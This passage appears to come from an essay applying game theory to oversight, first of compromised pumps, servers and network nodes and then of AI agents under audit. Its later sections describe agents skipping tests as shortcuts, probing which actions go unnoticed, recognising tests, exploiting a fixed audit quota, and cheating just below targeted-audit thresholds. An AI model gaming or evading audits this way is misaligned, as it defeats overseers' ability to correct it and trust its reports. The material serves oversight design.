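2. The valve opens or shuts.
3. Chance decides whether the pump is hostile (80%) or cooperative (20%).
4. A cooperative pump opens or closes to suit the system, and a hostile pump stays closed.

The valve has to act on the probability alone, because it moves before the pump's type is known. The tank scores 30 for normal operation, 0 if the water supply stops, −15 if the pump is idle and −30 if the tank overflows. Cooperative components divide this score according to their Shapley values, which measure each one's average contribution to the result. Unless engineers specify the attacker's payoff, the hostile component receives the negative of the system's score.

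Suppose the level is low. To simplify the game, suppose also that opening the valve leads to normal operation with a working pump and to an overflow with a hostile one, while a shut valve stops the supply in either case. Opening the valve then scores an average of

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−30) = −18

and shutting it scores 0, so the valve should stay shut. It should open only if the probability of a hostile pump is below 50%. The solutions that Zhang and colleagues report for the two extremes agree with this. If every component is normal, the valve opens when the level is low and shuts when it is high. If the pump is certainly hostile, the valve stays shut at both levels.

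The hostile pump has only one action, so the example is less strategic than it looks. A pump that had jammed by accident with probability 0.8 would lead to the same decision.

A second attack, on the indicator, is closer to a real contest of strategies. In the experiment, a compromised indicator always reports the opposite of the true level. If the attack is certain, the valve's best policy is to act on the opposite of every report. But an attacker who discovered this policy could switch to accurate reports, and the valve would then do the wrong thing every time. Against an attacker who can adapt, the valve should ignore the reports.

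The game may also have more than one solution. When the indicator has an 80% probability of being hostile, the game has 31 equilibria in which no player randomises. A managing system can pick one and coordinate the cooperative components around it, but it cannot make a hostile component follow it.

### Results on three systems

The first test used a version of Znn.com with three servers, two of which might be compromised and, if so, would discard every request. As the risk rose, the site sent more requests to the safe server. When both of the others were certain to be compromised, it still sent the safe server only about 84% of requests, because overloading it would have lost more utility than answering the rest would have gained. Average utility over all the combinations of risk was 80.4, about 15% more than with an earlier planning method based on probabilistic model checking. With no attack,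 the two methods did equally well.

The second test was a network of seven nodes that passes a packet from node 1 to node 5. The score is 10 minus the number of steps. The shortest route, through node 2, takes two steps and scores 8, and a safe route takes four and scores 6. If node 2 is hostile, it sends the packet back, and the journey takes six steps and scores 4. With probability p that node 2 is hostile, the short route is therefore better if

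8 × (1 − p) + 4 × p > 6

or when p is below 50%, which is the threshold in the paper's results. The game-based method did better than always trying the shortest route first. However, the comparison mostly shows the value of taking the risk into account at all, since each hostile node does one predictable thing.

The last test concerned Secure Water Treatment, a small working copy of a city's treatment plant built for security research. Zhang and colleagues modelled eight of its valves and pumps as players and used a simulator to calculate payoffs for every pair that an attacker might take over. The plant's utility fell from 40 to 35 when one pump was compromised, to 36.2 when one valve was, and to 31.2 when both were. Compromising another valve made no difference. Such figures can help an owner decide which parts to protect first. The researchers did not compare their method with any other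 on this system.

Solving the game took 0.75 seconds with five components and 99 seconds with eight. The managing system therefore solves many cases in advance and, during an attack, looks up the solution to the case closest to its current estimates. Estimating the probabilities takes about two seconds, and the lookup takes a hundredth of a second.

### Knowledge that an overseer of AI agents lacks

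Bayesian games let players keep their types private but assume that everyone knows the possible actions, the payoffs and the probability of each type. Engineers can supply much of this information for a water tank, but an overseer of AI agents usually has much less of it.

The valve has only two actions, but a command-line agent has many more. The overseer can make the agent's game manageable by restricting it to a catalogue of actions, or by grouping actions by their worst effects, such as "spends money" or "deletes data". Grouping takes less work, but the solution may be wrong if two actions in the same group have very different consequences.

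Payoffs are harder to establish. If the agent wants to finish its repair quickly, it has no reason to damage the site for its own sake, so setting its payoff to the negative of the owner's score would misrepresent its goal. In the inspection game, the agent gains 1 from a shortcut and the overseer loses 20, but both would be content with a way to finish the tests in half the time. A model of pure conflict cannot represent a solution that suits both. Kinneer and colleagues allow for payoffs that are only partly opposed, which suits AI agents better, but someone still has to specify those payoffs.

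The type probabilities in the water-treatment study come from neural networks trained on simulated attacks. There is no comparable collection of agents known to be hostile. Published rates of cheating can't supply these probabilities, because an agent cheating in 4% of runs does not mean there is a 4% chance that it always works against its owner. A sensitivity analysis like the one by Kinneer and colleagues partly helps. The overseer can solve the game for a range of probabilities, and if the best action is the same throughout, it does not need the exact figure.

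Zhang and colleagues also draw each component's type at random, independently of the others. That may be reasonable for a pump and a valve, but agents that use the same language model are likely to share any hostile tendency. So although moving work from a suspect server to a healthy one protects Znn.com, moving it from one copy of an agent to another would achieve little.

Each component in the 2021 game also acts only once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not represent a patient attacker, and plan to extend the model to several stages. An agent works through hundreds of steps and may remember what the overseer did earlier, so it could test which actions go unnoticed before taking a consequential one.

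The general method still applies to AI agents when these inputs are missing. An overseer who writes down what an agent could gain has to predict how a new policy might change the agent's behaviour. Estimates from past behaviour leave out this change.

### Planning for the worst when the agent is cooperative

An overseer that does not know the agent's payoffs can plan as if the agent wanted to do as much harm as possible. Suppose it can restrict the agent to a short list of safe repairs, which is worth 6 a day whatever the agent's type. Giving it full access is worth 10 a day with a cooperative agent and loses 100 with a hostile one. If the probability of a hostile agent is h, full access is better on average when

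10 × (1 − h) − 100 × h > 6

or when h is below about 3.6%. At 1%, full access averages 8.9 a day and the restriction gives up almost a third of that. At 5%, full access averages only 4.5, so the restriction is better. A worst-case planner chooses the restriction at every value of h above zero, and with a cooperative agent it loses 4 a day for nothing.

Averages also have a weakness, because the 3.6% threshold depends on the loss of 100. If a hostile agent could wait for a day when it could do 1,000 of damage, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%. The overseer should therefore set the loss at the most harm the agent's permissions allow, even if past incidents were small. Few owners could show that the probability is below 0.4%, because open observation reveals little about a strategic agent.

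Reducing the possible harm is often easier than estimating the agent's type. If backups limited the loss to 20, full access would be worthwhile as long as the probability that the agent is hostile was no more than about 13%. An overseer can also plan for the worst case when an action could cause severe or permanent damage, such as deleting the last backup, and rely on averages for minor actions, such as renting a €20 server. Most of a cooperative agent's work can then go ahead, and a hostile agent gains less by waiting.

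### Announced and hidden audits

At the inspection game's equilibrium, the overseer loses 1,000 per 1,000 repairs. The overseer can do much better by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it. If it audits 21% of repairs, the agent loses 0.05 on average by taking the shortcut, so a rational agent never takes it, and the overseer's only loss is 210 for audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* similarly shows that an inspector who commits to a random strategy gets legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain.

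The rate has to be slightly above 20% because at exactly 20% the agent has no reason to prefer either choice. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) assumes the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor in such cases. Its optimal policies do not yet cover noisy or partial checks, which are common in audits of software repairs.

Keeping the promise is difficult because audits that deter shortcuts find nothing. After 210 clean results, each further audit looks like a waste, and an owner who cuts the rate gives the agent a reason to start taking shortcuts. A harsher penalty does not solve this. If the agent lost 9 instead of 4 when a shortcut was detected, an overseer without a commitment would audit only 10% of repairs in equilibrium, and the agent would still take shortcuts in 5% of all repairs. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point about language models, that stronger penalties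 can weaken the incentive to audit. With a commitment, the higher penalty helps, because an announced audit rate of 11% would be enough to deter shortcuts.

The overseer can announce the audit rate while hiding which repairs it will check. A fixed monthly quota is risky if the agent can count the audits, because once the overseer has used up its quota for September, the agent can take shortcuts until October. Deciding at random whether to audit each repair, independently of the others, removes that opportunity.

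Hiding the existence of the audits shows how the agent behaves when it expects no check, but it deters nothing until the agent learns of them. Suppose the overseer secretly audits 20% of repairs and the agent believes that nobody audits any. The agent takes the shortcut every time, the overseer misses 800 shortcuts, and the total cost is 16,200. The overseer can instead study this behaviour on a copy of the site, where skipped tests do no harm, although some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. For live work with serious consequences, announced audits are better if the agent responds to them.

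Some evidence on auditing comes from model training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models with a flawed reward that sometimes gave high scores to impressive but poor answers. Audits replaced this reward with a more accurate one and added a fine if the flawed score was much too high. The researchers kept the expected fine constant, so the fine at an audit rate of 2% was ten times as large as the fine at 20%. A simple model of deterrence predicts that the two rates should work equally well, but the 20% rate improved the models' win rate in comparisons of answer quality by about 4 percentage points, while the 2% rate was barely better than no audits. Part of the gain may come from receiving the accurate reward ten times as often, rather than from the greater certainty of a fine.

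Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with targeted ones, which checked an answer whenever one reward model scored it much higher than another did. Per audit, random audits were as effective as targeted ones. Under targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, which the researchers call a first sign of evasion. Random audits have no such threshold, which is another reason to combine targeted checks with a random sample.

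None of this shows that a deployed agent would respond to an announced audit rate. The overseer could check this with the two-group test for strategic conduct, announcing a 10% audit rate for one group of repairs and 30% for the other. The inspection game predicts that the agent would take a shortcut in every repair in the first group and none in the second. A smaller difference would still help the overseer estimate roughly how the agent's use of shortcuts depends on the audit rate.
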